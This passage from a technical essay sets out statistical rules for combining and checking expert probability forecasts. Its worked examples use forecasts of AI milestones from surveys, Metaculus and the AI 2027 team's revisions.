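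Arieli and colleagues propose a rule that reaches this limit. It is a weighted mean in which forecasts near 0 or 1 count for more. They define the precision of a forecast x as 1/(x(1 − x)), so a forecast of 0.5 has precision 4 and a forecast of 0.9 has about 11. If the two forecasts are at most 0.4 apart, the weights are proportional to the precisions. Otherwise they are proportional to the square roots of the precisions, which favours the confident expert less. The lower limit is proved analytically, but the claim that this rule attains it depends on a numerical search for the worst case. The upper figures in the rest of this section also depend on numerical searches, unless otherwise noted.

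### Two experts with independent evidence

The other case that Arieli and colleagues solve, or nearly solve, has two experts with conditionally independent signals. Under Bayes' rule, the combined odds are then the product of the experts' odds divided by the prior odds. The analyst lacks only the prior, but it matters a great deal. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give an example in which the prior chance of rain is 30% and each forecaster's evidence moves her to either 10% or 50%. If both say 50%, the correct combined forecast is 70%, which no rule that stays between the two forecasts can produce.

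The average-prior rule uses the mean forecast, m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, as a guess at the prior:

f/(1 − f) = [x₁/(1 − x₁)] · [x₂/(1 − x₂)] ÷ [m/(1 − m)].

This guess makes some sense because, before any evidence arrives, the expected value of each expert's forecast is the prior. The mean of the two forecasts therefore equals the prior on average, though it may be far off in a given case. For A and B, the product of the odds is 3.86, as before. Dividing it by 1.5, the odds for the mean forecast of 0.60, gives odds of 2.57, or a probability of 0.72.

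The regret of this rule is 0.0260, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. This lower limit is the same as in the nested case, although the construction is different. The adversary sets the prior to either 0.19 or 0.81 and arranges for both experts to often say 0.5. When they do, each expert's separate evidence has moved the prior to 0.5, so the combined evidence moves it from 0.19 to 0.81 or from 0.81 to 0.19. The analyst sees two forecasts of 0.5 in both cases and can do no better than forecast 0.5.

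Later work almost closed the gap between 0.0260 and 0.0225. Guo and colleagues used a program that assigns a weight to each information structure on a fine grid, finds the rule that does best against the weighted mixture, shifts weight towards the structures where that rule has the most regret, and repeats. The resulting rule has a regret of 0.0226 but no formula. It differs from the average-prior rule mainly when both experts are nearly certain. It combines two forecasts of 0.9 into an aggregate above 0.9, whereas the average-prior rule returns the shared forecast whenever the experts agree.

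Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, reach the same figure with a formula that fits on one line:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α · [ln(x₁/(1 − x₁)) + ln(x₂/(1 − x₂))].

With α = 0.5, the rule is ordinary log-odds pooling. They find that α = 0.5168 lowers the regret to 0.0226. For A and B, this value gives 0.67, almost the same as ordinary log-odds pooling. So log-odds pooling, which the previous section justified on other grounds, is close to the best available rule for two experts with independent evidence.

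### How the rules are related

The precision rule and the average-prior rule look unrelated, but they are partly the same rule. With weights of 1/(x(1 − x)), the weighted mean is

[1/(1 − x₁) + 1/(1 − x₂)] ÷ [1/(x₁(1 − x₁)) + 1/(x₂(1 − x₂))].

Multiplying the top and bottom by x₁x₂(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) turns this into

x₁x₂(2 − x₁ − x₂) ÷ [x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂)].

The average-prior rule, written as a probability, is

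x₁x₂(1 − m) ÷ [x₁x₂(1 − m) + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)m].

Doubling the top and bottom and replacing 2m by x₁ + x₂ makes the top x₁x₂(2 − x₁ − x₂), as before. The bottom becomes x₁x₂(2 − x₁ − x₂) + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(x₁ + x₂). Multiplying this out cancels the cubic terms and leaves x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂), so the two expressions are identical.

The square-root weights also simplify. They give

√(x₁x₂) ÷ [√(x₁x₂) + √((1 − x₁)(1 − x₂))],

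which is the log-odds pool. The precision rule therefore amounts to the average-prior rule for forecasts up to 0.4 apart and log-odds pooling for forecasts further apart. A and B are 0.6 apart, so the precision rule gives 0.66 for them, not 0.72.

The average-prior rule's worst case explains the switch. The prior is 0.12, one expert knows nothing beyond it, and the other ends up at either 0 or about 0.75. When the forecasts are 0.12 and 0.75, the right answer is 0.75, but the rule gives 0.34. The first expert's evidence is trivially independent of the second's, and she also knows strictly less, so this structure belongs to both the independent and nested classes. The average-prior rule's regret is 0.0260 in the nested case too.

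The proof for nested information explains this overlap. It shows that, for any rule that treats the experts alike, the worst structures are ones in which the less informed expert knows only the prior. These structures are also conditionally independent, so the rule's worst-case regret is never higher on nested information than on conditionally independent signals. The log-odds rule with α = 0.5168 therefore comes within about 0.0001 of the best possible regret in both cases, and an analyst needn't decide which one she faces.

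Another advantage of the log-odds rule for AI milestones is that the aggregate never falls when a forecast rises. The average-prior rule shares this property, but the precision rule lacks it because its aggregate jumps when the forecasts are 0.4 apart, and the jump can be downward. If one expert says 0.50 and the other 0.90, the precision rule gives 0.79. If the second expert raises her forecast to 0.91, the aggregate drops to 0.76. An analyst who applied the precision rule date by date to two cumulative curves could therefore get an aggregate curve that falls, implying that a milestone was more likely to arrive by 2034 than by 2035. Because the log-odds and average-prior rules never fall when a forecast rises, they also work with the bounds from the previous section. If one expert's probability is only known to lie in an interval, applying either rule to the two ends of that interval gives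 the ends of the interval for the aggregate.

All these rules treat a forecast of 0 or 1 as final. This is correct in the theory, because a Bayesian who forecasts 0 is never wrong. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median chance of full automation of labour within ten years was 0%, and few of the respondents who answered 0% can have had proof that it would not happen. A later section covers experts who are biased or overconfident.

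### The range of answers with the best guarantee

For A's 0.90 and B's 0.30, a short calculation shows which aggregates are compatible with the lowest possible regret.

Suppose B knows only the prior, so the prior is 0.30, and A's evidence leads her to forecast either 0 or 0.90. Her forecasts must average 0.30, so she forecasts 0.90 a third of the time. When she does, the right answer is 0.90, and a rule that returns *a* for this pair of forecasts has a regret of at least (0.90 − *a*)²/3. To keep this bound to 0.0225 or less, *a* must be at least 0.64.

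Suppose A knows only the prior of 0.90, and B's evidence leads her either to 1 or to 0.30. She reaches 0.30 one time in seven. When she does, the right answer is 0.30, so the regret is at least (a − 0.30)²/7, and the aggregate can be at most 0.70.

Any rule with the best guarantee must therefore return a value between 0.64 and 0.70. The mean of 0.60 is too low and the average-prior rule's 0.72 is slightly too high, while the log-odds pool is well within the range. The aggregate has to lean towards A's 0.90 because this pair of forecasts can occur more often when A knows more. A forecaster who starts at 0.30 can move to 0.90 up to a third of the time, but one who starts at 0.90 can move to 0.30 at most a seventh of the time.

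### Why more experts do not help

Under conditional independence with an unknown prior, the guarantee gets worse as the panel grows and eventually returns to 1/4.

With n experts, Bayes' rule says to multiply all their odds and divide by the prior odds n − 1 times, because each expert has already counted the prior once. Any error in the guessed prior is repeated just as often. Suppose every expert on an invented panel gives a milestone a probability of 0.30:

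| | Right answer if the prior is 0.25 | Right answer if the prior is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 experts | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 10 experts | 0.80 | 0.05 |

If the prior was 0.25, ten people have independently found evidence for the milestone, and together that evidence is strong enough that the milestone will probably be reached. If the prior was 0.35, the same forecasts imply that all ten found evidence against it, and it will almost certainly not be reached. Nobody reported the prior, so the forecasts alone can't show which conclusion is right.

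A larger panel doesn't resolve the ambiguity, even when the experts disagree and the analyst sees all their forecasts. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, each expert says either 0.25 or 0.75. Suppose three quarters of a very large panel say 0.75. If the prior was 0.5, the event will happen. If the prior was 0.7, it won't, because a true event would have led about 96% of the panel to say 0.75. With suitable odds on the two priors, this pattern appears 37.5% of the time, and the event is then equally likely to happen or not. The analyst's best forecast is then 0.5, while the all-knowing forecaster is almost certain and right. Any rule therefore has a regret of at least about 0.375 × 1/4, or 0.09.

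The adversary can add a third prior, under which the 96% pattern is ambiguous as well, then a fourth, and so on. With forecasts closer and closer to 0.5 and a long enough chain of priors, nearly every pattern becomes ambiguous. Arieli and colleagues prove that the regret of any rule is at least

1/4 − 3√(ln n / n).

This bound is below zero, and so has no effect, until there are about a thousand experts. For 2,778 experts, the number of respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, it is about 0.09. In the example with two priors, the problem arises with far fewer experts, since a hundred are enough to bring the all-knowing forecaster close to certainty.

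This result is partly due to how regret is defined. Regret measures how far the analyst falls short of an all-knowing forecaster who also benefits from each new expert, so it can grow even when the analyst's own forecasts get no worse. But the analyst also faces real ambiguity about what the panel's forecasts mean. Knowing the prior would remove it, because under conditional independence the all-knowing forecaster needs only the prior and the panel's forecasts.

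For AI panels, conditional independence is the least believable assumption. It would mean that a thousand researchers each had unrelated evidence, which together would nearly settle whether AI will reach a milestone decades from now. Researchers mostly read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks. If their evidence overlaps heavily, the all-knowing forecaster is not certain either, and the regret from this source is smaller. But the analyst can't drop the assumption without replacing it, because with no assumption the guarantee is again 1/4.

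### Evidence about conditions, not outcomes

The model so far assumes that experts observe signals that are independent given the outcome, as though the outcome had already happened and left evidence, which is a strange assumption for a milestone in 2030. Experts today can observe something more like the state of the field, such as whether a new training method keeps working at larger scale. Even someone who knew this state perfectly could only say how likely the milestone was.

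Chen and colleagues adapt the model to this situation, though with weather, elections and medicine in mind rather than AI. The event has probability θ₁ in one of two possible underlying states and θ₂ in the other, and the analyst knows neither number. The experts' signals are independent given the state. The earlier model is the special case in which θ₁ is 0 and θ₂ is 1.

The lower limit on worst-case regret when combining two experts' forecasts has risen from 0.0225 to 31/1326, or about 0.0234. In the proof, an adversary chooses at random between two worlds. The milestone's probability is 0 or 5/6 in the first world, depending on the state, and 1/6 or 1 in the second. In both worlds, each expert says either 1/6 or 5/6. When the experts disagree, the right answer is 5/6 in the first world, because only the higher state can lead an expert to say 5/6, and 1/6 in the second, because only the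 lower state can lead an expert to say 1/6. The analyst can't tell which world it is and has to say 0.5.

The log-odds rule performs best in this case, with a larger α of 0.585 and a regret of 0.0255. The average-prior rule's regret rises from 0.0260 to 0.0311. The results for nested information don't change, because the better informed expert's forecast is still the right answer there, whatever the states are.

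| Rule | Aggregate of 0.90 and 0.30 | Regret, nested information | Regret, independent given the outcome | Regret, independent given an unknown state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average-prior rule | 0.72 | 0.0260 | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| Log-odds rule, α = 0.5168 | 0.67 | 0.0226 | 0.0226 | not reported |
| Log-odds rule, α = 0.585 | 0.69 | not reported | not reported | 0.0255 |
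| Lower limit for any rule | | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |

The two log-odds rules differ by 0.02 for A and B, so the choice of α hardly matters here. It matters more when both experts are confident in the same direction. Two forecasts of 0.10 combine to give 0.09 with the smaller α and 0.07 with the larger one.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a restriction that allows more than two experts and some overlap in what they know. They argue that the example with the chips and the software is hopeless because the two pieces of evidence are complements, worthless separately but decisive together. The pieces are substitutes if evidence has diminishing returns, meaning that learning what one expert knows is less valuable once you know what the others know. In that case, a rule can draw useful information from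 the individual forecasts.

The plain version of this condition is too weak. A counterexample based on a method for splitting a secret among several people satisfies it, yet leaves the aggregator no better off than if she had picked one expert at random. The paper therefore uses a stronger condition, called projective substitutes. It concerns how well one group of experts could predict what another group would believe after pooling its evidence. For any two groups, telling both what some further expert knows must never increase the expected squared error of this prediction.

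They also measure success differently, by the improvement over the prior as a share of the improvement that the all-knowing forecaster achieves. Suppose the prior alone has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the all-knowing forecaster gets 0.06. A guarantee of 0.7 then means an improvement of at least 0.07 out of the possible 0.10. These shares can't be compared with the regrets above.

For two experts, the mean guarantees a share of 0.706, the most that any rule using only the forecasts can guarantee. Here too, a larger panel does not improve the guarantee, which falls to 0.248 for seven experts and then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. For seven experts, no rule using only the forecasts can guarantee more than 0.265.

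The picture improves if the analyst knows the prior. She can then extremize, by moving the mean further from the prior:

aggregate = mean + (d − 1)(mean − prior).

Neyman and Roughgarden explain the idea with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one toss come up heads estimates that chance at 2/3. If two experts have each seen a different toss come up heads, their mean is also 2/3, but someone who had seen both tosses would say 3/4, because averaging counts only one toss's worth of evidence. With a prior of 1/2, going from 2/3 to 3/4 corresponds to d = 1.5.

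The right d depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. It should be 1 if they all know the same thing, and equal to the number of experts if each holds a separate piece of a sum. The best compromise found is about 1.29 for two experts and rises towards √3 (about 1.73) as the panel grows. Using it raises the guaranteed share from 0.706 to 0.760 for two experts, which is provably the best possible, and from 0.248 to 0.314 for seven.

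A and B have a mean of 0.60. With d = 1.29, a prior of 0.5 gives an aggregate of 0.63, and a prior of 0.2 gives 0.72. The formula is meant for quantities in general, so it can produce values above 1 or below 0. The analyst should cut these off at 1 or 0, which can only bring the aggregate closer to the all-knowing forecast.

The prior is hard to determine for AI milestones. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey who gave probabilities put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years at about 0.35 on average. With d = 1.73, this becomes 0.53 if the prior is 0.10 and 0.24 if the prior is 0.50. The survey didn't collect a prior, which would have to be the probability that all the respondents shared before they saw the evidence on which they differ. An analyst could substitute the share of comparable technologies that arrived on time, but she would have to choose which technologies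 to count as comparable, and in this example her choice would determine whether the forecast goes up or down.

The substitutes condition is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. Suppose a milestone needs both a new algorithm and enough chips, each has an independent chance of 1/2, and a different expert knows about each. The prior is 1/4, with an expected Brier score of 3/16. Learning about the algorithm alone reduces the expected score to 2/16, and learning about the chips as well reduces it to 0. The second reduction is twice as large as the first, so returns increase and the condition fails. Many AI milestones presumably need several ingredients that different people know about.

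### How much weight to give the worst case

None of these papers applies its rule to an AI milestone. Their examples are rain, hospital patients, elections and economic growth. Everything above about A and B, or about the AI surveys, applies the theory to AI milestones, where its assumption of a shared prior is doubtful.

An obvious objection to minimax-regret rules is that they guard against an adversary, and the analyst doesn't face one. The worst case for nested information requires an expert who becomes completely certain roughly three quarters of the time. The worst case with no restrictions requires two pieces of evidence that reveal far more together than separately. An analyst who gives up accuracy in ordinary cases to protect against these may be making a bad trade.

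Arieli and colleagues reply that some decisions come only once, and even someone who will consult the same experts many times has to start somewhere. For a single unresolved milestone, they are right to reject the alternative, which is to use typical information structures instead of the worst ones. An analyst would need to know which structures are typical, and she can't learn that from one event with no outcome, however many rounds of forecasts it has. She would have to invent a distribution over them and defend it.

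This justifies not fitting a model, but it doesn't justify any particular list of possible structures, and the guarantee depends mostly on that list. The best guarantee is 0.0225 if one expert knows more than the other, and 1/4 if any structure is allowed. An analyst who assumes the first is making a strong claim about AI experts, with no more data to support it than she would have for a model. The case for the log-odds rule is that it does nearly as well as possible under two quite different assumptions, and little is lost by using it. For A and B, it moves the aggregate from the mean's 0.60 to about 0.67.

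There is some evidence that regret is a sensible choice if one is going to minimize a worst case. Guo and colleagues computed the best rule under three criteria: regret, the aggregator's expected loss alone, and the ratio of that loss to the all-knowing forecaster's. They compared the rules over a range of information structures. The rule that minimizes regret did better overall, because the other criteria depend on only a few structures. A ratio of losses, for example, becomes very large wherever the all-knowing forecaster is nearly perfect. They take this as a criticism of ratios in general and mention Neyman and Roughgarden's work when making it. But Neyman and Roughgarden use a ratio of improvements over the prior, which behaves differently, so the experiment doesn't settle whether theirs is a poor criterion.

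An analyst who finds complete certainty implausible can also get a better guarantee by saying so in advance. Suppose she assumes that all the experts' evidence together could never justify a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8 for a distant milestone. Always answering 0.5 then has a regret of at most 0.3² = 0.09, for any number of experts and however their evidence is related. For two experts with independent evidence about the underlying state, a calculation in Chen and colleagues implies a tighter bound, provided that the probabilities θ₁ and θ₂ also lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The analyst can rescale the forecasts linearly so that 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 1, apply the log-odds rule with α = 0.585, and reverse the rescaling. This multiplies every error by 0.6 and the regret by 0.36, so the regret falls from 0.0255 to about 0.009 and the root-mean-square error from 0.16 to about 0.10.

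These limits are a judgement about AI, and a forecast can fall outside them, as A's 0.90 does. Either A has a kind of evidence that the analyst had ruled out, or A is overconfident. A rule that uses only the two forecasts cannot distinguish between these cases.

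## Checking how forecasts were revised

The rules in the previous section use only each expert's newest forecast, so A's 0.90 counts the same whether she has said 0.90 for years or, as in the example, said 0.20 two years earlier. Her earlier forecasts show how she reacts to evidence, and an analyst can check those reactions long before the outcome is known, without modeling the evidence itself.

### Probabilities should not drift, but dates may

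Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.20 that a milestone will be reached by the end of 2030, and she knows that a laboratory will publish the result of an experiment next year. If the experiment succeeds, she will raise her forecast to 0.50, and if it fails, she will lower it to 0.10. She must think the experiment has a one in four chance of success, because 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20. If she thought success and failure equally likely, she would expect next year's forecast to be 0.30, so she should forecast 0.30 now.

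The same reasoning works for any kind of evidence. A coherent forecaster's successive probabilities for a fixed event form a martingale, meaning that her expected next probability, given everything she knows, equals her current one. This requires that she forget nothing and expect to update by Bayes' rule. The expectation is based on her own beliefs, so if she starts from a badly mistaken prior, a better informed observer may be able to predict her revisions even though she updates correctly.

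An expert's median arrival date is not a martingale. Suppose she thinks that the milestone, if it has not arrived yet, has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, and that she will learn only whether it has arrived. Her median starts at year 14 and moves one year later for each year that passes without the milestone, so after five such years it is year 19.

She can predict this change. Next year her median will be year 15 if the milestone hasn't arrived (probability 0.95) and year 1 if it has (probability 0.05), for an average of 14.3, compared with 14 now. But her probability that the milestone arrives by the end of year 10 is 0.40 now and will still be 0.40 on average next year, since it will be 0.37 if the milestone hasn't arrived and 1 if it has.

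A coherent forecaster can also expect her median to move earlier. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to 2060 and a 40% chance to 2030, and a test next year will show which is right. Her median is now 2060, but her expected median after the test is 0.6 × 2060 + 0.4 × 2030 = 2048. A predictable shift in a median, in either direction, therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake. To test her for coherence, an analyst needs her probabilities for a fixed date.

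### Steady drift and skewed updates

Even a probability for a fixed date can move in the same direction round after round. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that people slowly update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better reasoner would have anticipated years earlier. Lewis replies in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that coherence fixes only the mean of a person's future forecasts. Their distribution can be skewed, with many small moves in one direction balanced by a few large moves in the other.

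The milestone with a constant yearly chance of arriving is an example of this. In most years the forecaster lowers her probability slightly, and in the few years when the milestone arrives, she raises it to 1. If it doesn't arrive within the ten years, her probability falls every year, from 0.40 to 0, and each revision is correct. She would have been overconfident if she had gone straight to 0 to avoid the predictable decline.

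Lewis argues that skew is common even without a deadline. In January 2022, he might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Since he thought Macron would probably win, he should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news, which would be more surprising, might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average forecast after the news is still 60%. Forecasts above 50% therefore tend to creep up, and those below 50% tend to creep down.

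This shows that steady drift does not prove irrationality, but it is a weaker defence of AI forecasters than it seems. A and B started at 0.20 and 0.10, where skew would usually produce small decreases, yet both rose every year. The passage of time alone moves median dates later, but the AI Impacts median for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the December 2024 round. Revisions like these need news to justify them, and an analyst can bound how much news a coherent forecaster could have expected.

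### How often a forecast can rise that far

If a coherent forecaster starts at p, the chance that her forecast ever reaches a higher value q is at most p/q. This is because if she stopped forecasting the first time she reached q, her average final forecast would still be p. That final forecast would be at least q if she reached q and at least 0 otherwise, so p is at least q times the chance of reaching q.

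Judged by their earlier forecasts, A therefore had at most a 0.20/0.90 = 22% chance of rising from 0.20 to 0.90, and B had at most a 33% chance of rising from 0.10 to 0.30. For falls, the same argument applies to the probability that the milestone does not arrive in time, so a forecast of 0.90 has at most a 0.10/0.80 = 12.5% chance of ever dropping to 0.20.

Neither A's record nor B's is surprising enough to show incoherence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a move from 5% to 100%, which would be surprising enough because it should happen at most 5% of the time.

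The bound holds for any number of rounds at any intervals, so it suits irregular AI surveys. It still holds if the analyst looks at the record and then sets q to the highest forecast so far, but not if she looks at many forecasters' records and then picks the most striking one. Of fifty coherent forecasters who start at 0.20, about eleven could be expected to reach 0.90, and they may well do so together if they all follow the same news.

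The bound also works with percentiles, which many AI forecasters use to give their answers. If someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date, there is at most a one in five chance that she will ever raise that chance to 50%. For a date she gives a 25% chance, the limit is one in two.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin developed a test that uses every revision, not just the highest forecast. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever evidence she receives, so if she keeps revising her forecast, she should on average also become more certain.

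The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast changes from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

At the time of the forecast p, the factor 2p − 1 is already known, and the expected value of p − p′ is zero because the forecasts form a martingale. The expected excess is therefore zero at every revision, and so is the expected total. For A and B the figures are as follows:

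| | Movement | Reduction in p(1 − p) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 | 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 | 0.18 |
| B: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.09 − 0.21 = −0.12 | 0.14 |

B's reduction is negative because she ended less certain than she began. She moved much less than A, but her excess is nearly as large because the excess measures a tendency to move towards 0.5. All of A's excess comes from her move from 0.20 to 0.50. Her larger jump from 0.50 to 0.90 adds nothing because 2p − 1 is zero at p = 0.5, so the test cannot detect errors in revisions that start at 0.5.

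An excess of 0.18 in one stream is weak evidence that the forecaster is incoherent. The coherent forecaster who was waiting for an experiment has the same excess if it succeeds and she moves from 0.20 to 0.50. If it fails and she moves to 0.10, her excess is −0.06. Success has a probability of 1/4 and failure 3/4, so her expected excess is zero. A may also be coherent and have an excess only because the less likely result occurred.

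A single stream counts against coherence only if it moves a great deal. A formula in Augenblick and Rabin implies that a coherent forecaster who starts at 0.20 has at most a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.2. To exceed that, A would have to move between 0.20 and 0.90 five times. Too little movement in a single stream is not evidence against coherence. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he never makes one, a coherent forecast of his victory rises in tiny steps, and the squared changes add up to almost nothing.

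The practical version of the test averages the excess over many streams, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3. A and B have a combined movement of 0.27, so reaching 3 would take about two dozen similar forecasters. Even two dozen would be too few if they were all reacting to the same few AI announcements, because the test requires independent observations.

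The paper applies the test to three sets of data, none of them about AI. In a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2014, more than three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. An algorithm's estimates of each team's chance of winning during baseball games moved slightly too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction in sports markets were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes.

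Several biases can produce excess movement. In the paper's simulations, a forecaster who gave new evidence 15% too much weight moved 16% too much, and one who gave her previous belief 15% too little weight moved 66% too much. Confirmation bias and underreaction usually produce too little movement, so finding excess movement narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify one.

Carelessness also adds movement. If each reported forecast includes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10, every revision adds 0.02 to the expected excess, which equals B's total movement over two years. Such errors are plausible in AI forecasts. A commenter on the April update from AI Futures Project first placed his timelines between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He added that his views were not very stable on reflection.

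The movement test suits AI milestones because it doesn't need outcomes. It can also catch errors that a calibration check misses. For example, someone who forgets all earlier evidence and responds only to the latest piece can be perfectly calibrated, yet her forecasts will keep jumping about without ever approaching certainty. But passing the test doesn't show that forecasts are informative, since someone who answers 0.5 every year also passes.

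### How AI forecasts have changed

AI forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved gradually later during 2021, sharply earlier in 2022 and 2023, and later again in the year to February 2026. Similarly, in 2023 and 2024 most forecasters who have published several dates for AGI moved their dates earlier, but most who revised in 2025 moved them later. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster in one collection of such forecasts who revised their date moved it earlier again. The comparison is rough because these people define AGI differently, sometimes from one forecast to the next, and the compiler had to round dates and guess some of the ranges.

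The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, have an unusually detailed record of revisions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept the scenario in 2027 partly because he still considered that the single most likely year. Co-author Lifland's median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November.

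Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier three times in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August figures for the Automated Coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives November forecasts for a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

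| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

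Without the second column, the table would understate the November change for Kokotajlo, whose median for coding was already in 2027. The conditions on the forecasts also changed. In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had not made clear whether their forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown of AI. Their written materials implied that the forecasts did, but some authors had assumed the opposite. Since then, the forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so some of the change from April to August could reflect a different question. The martingale property also holds only under that condition. If governments slow AI down, these conditional forecasts could drift without anyone having made an error.

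Other revisions involved beliefs rather than definitions. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can complete, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length that an Automated Coder must complete 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one. The milestone stayed the same, so a coherent forecaster should still have expected, in advance, no average change in their probabilities.

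The p/q bound is only a loose check on the November revision. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving before January 2030, so his probability for the end of 2027 was between 0.10 and 0.50. In November he thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027. If that milestone entails the Automated Coder, which is easier, his probability for the Automated Coder by that date had risen to at least 0.50. A coherent forecaster who started at 0.10 had at most a 20% chance of rising that far, but a rise from just below 0.50 would be unremarkable. The bound would be much more informative if he had published one probability for the same date in both rounds.

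The evidence that prompted the revision is a better test case. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

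The estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But suppose the authors now think it as likely as not that the true factor is at least 1.7. A coherent forecast has at most an 8% chance of rising from 0.04 to 0.50. That is a reason to suspect the model, but not necessarily its authors, because their own forecasts also allowed for errors in it. They have started looking for what went wrong. If they conclude that the model left out a possibility, the martingale property will be little help in correcting it, because it assumes that the forecaster had considered every possibility from the start.

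People disagree about whether the forecasters overreacted. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that many of those now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier, since a report from inside Anthropic was always likely to match what the company had been saying about its pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. He argues that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, but that getting from there to AI that outperforms experts at everything may depend on things the report did not cover, such as data from other fields.

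Underreaction before the report and overreaction to it would produce different patterns in a long record of forecasts, but we can't tell them apart from one revision by a few people who read the same report. Tadepalli's objection is more useful to an analyst because it identifies which forecasts should have changed. If he is right, a large revision may be reasonable for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but an equally large one is not reasonable for AI that surpasses experts in every field.

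A new round of forecasts may not make forecasters more certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty about the Automated Coder, AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow. If the milestone came to look further away, the remaining probability would spread over many more years.

### Extrapolating the revisions

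AI forecasts that have been moving earlier may not keep moving at the same rate. In 2023, a forum user fitted a straight line to Metaculus's median dates for the first general AI system. The median had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year, and at that rate it would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. Four months after that day, the Metaculus median was 2033.

The fit was fragile from the start. An earlier download of the same data had given a date about four months sooner. Using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the fitted line had forecasts falling by 16 years per year and put AGI on 31 October 2023. Other readers of the plot saw a single steep revision in early 2022 with little change afterwards, rather than a steady trend.

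In the AI Impacts series, too, the choice of survey rounds changes the extrapolated date by about 25 years. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only two years earlier. If that trend continued in a straight line, the forecast year would equal the survey year around 2050. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved twelve years earlier, and extending that trend gives a date around 2025.

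More data would not fix this, because the method assumes that forecasters will keep being surprised in the same direction. Their 2023 forecasts already reflect the news that surprised them in 2022. For a fixed event, a coherent forecaster's best prediction of her next probability is her current one, however much she has revised it before. Someone who predicts further movement is claiming that the forecasters update too slowly, and needs separate evidence for that. Lewis suggests looking at resolved questions. If people update too slowly, their later forecasts on a question should be more underconfident than their first ones.

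A group's average forecast can change predictably even when each member is coherent. In the coin example from the previous section, both experts start at 2/3 and move to 3/4 after sharing their evidence. An observer who knew how they had got that evidence could predict that their average would rise. The rise stops at 3/4 because the experts then have nothing left to share, but a straight line through 2/3 and 3/4 would reach 1 after three more exchanges.

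## Weighting new forecasts against old ones

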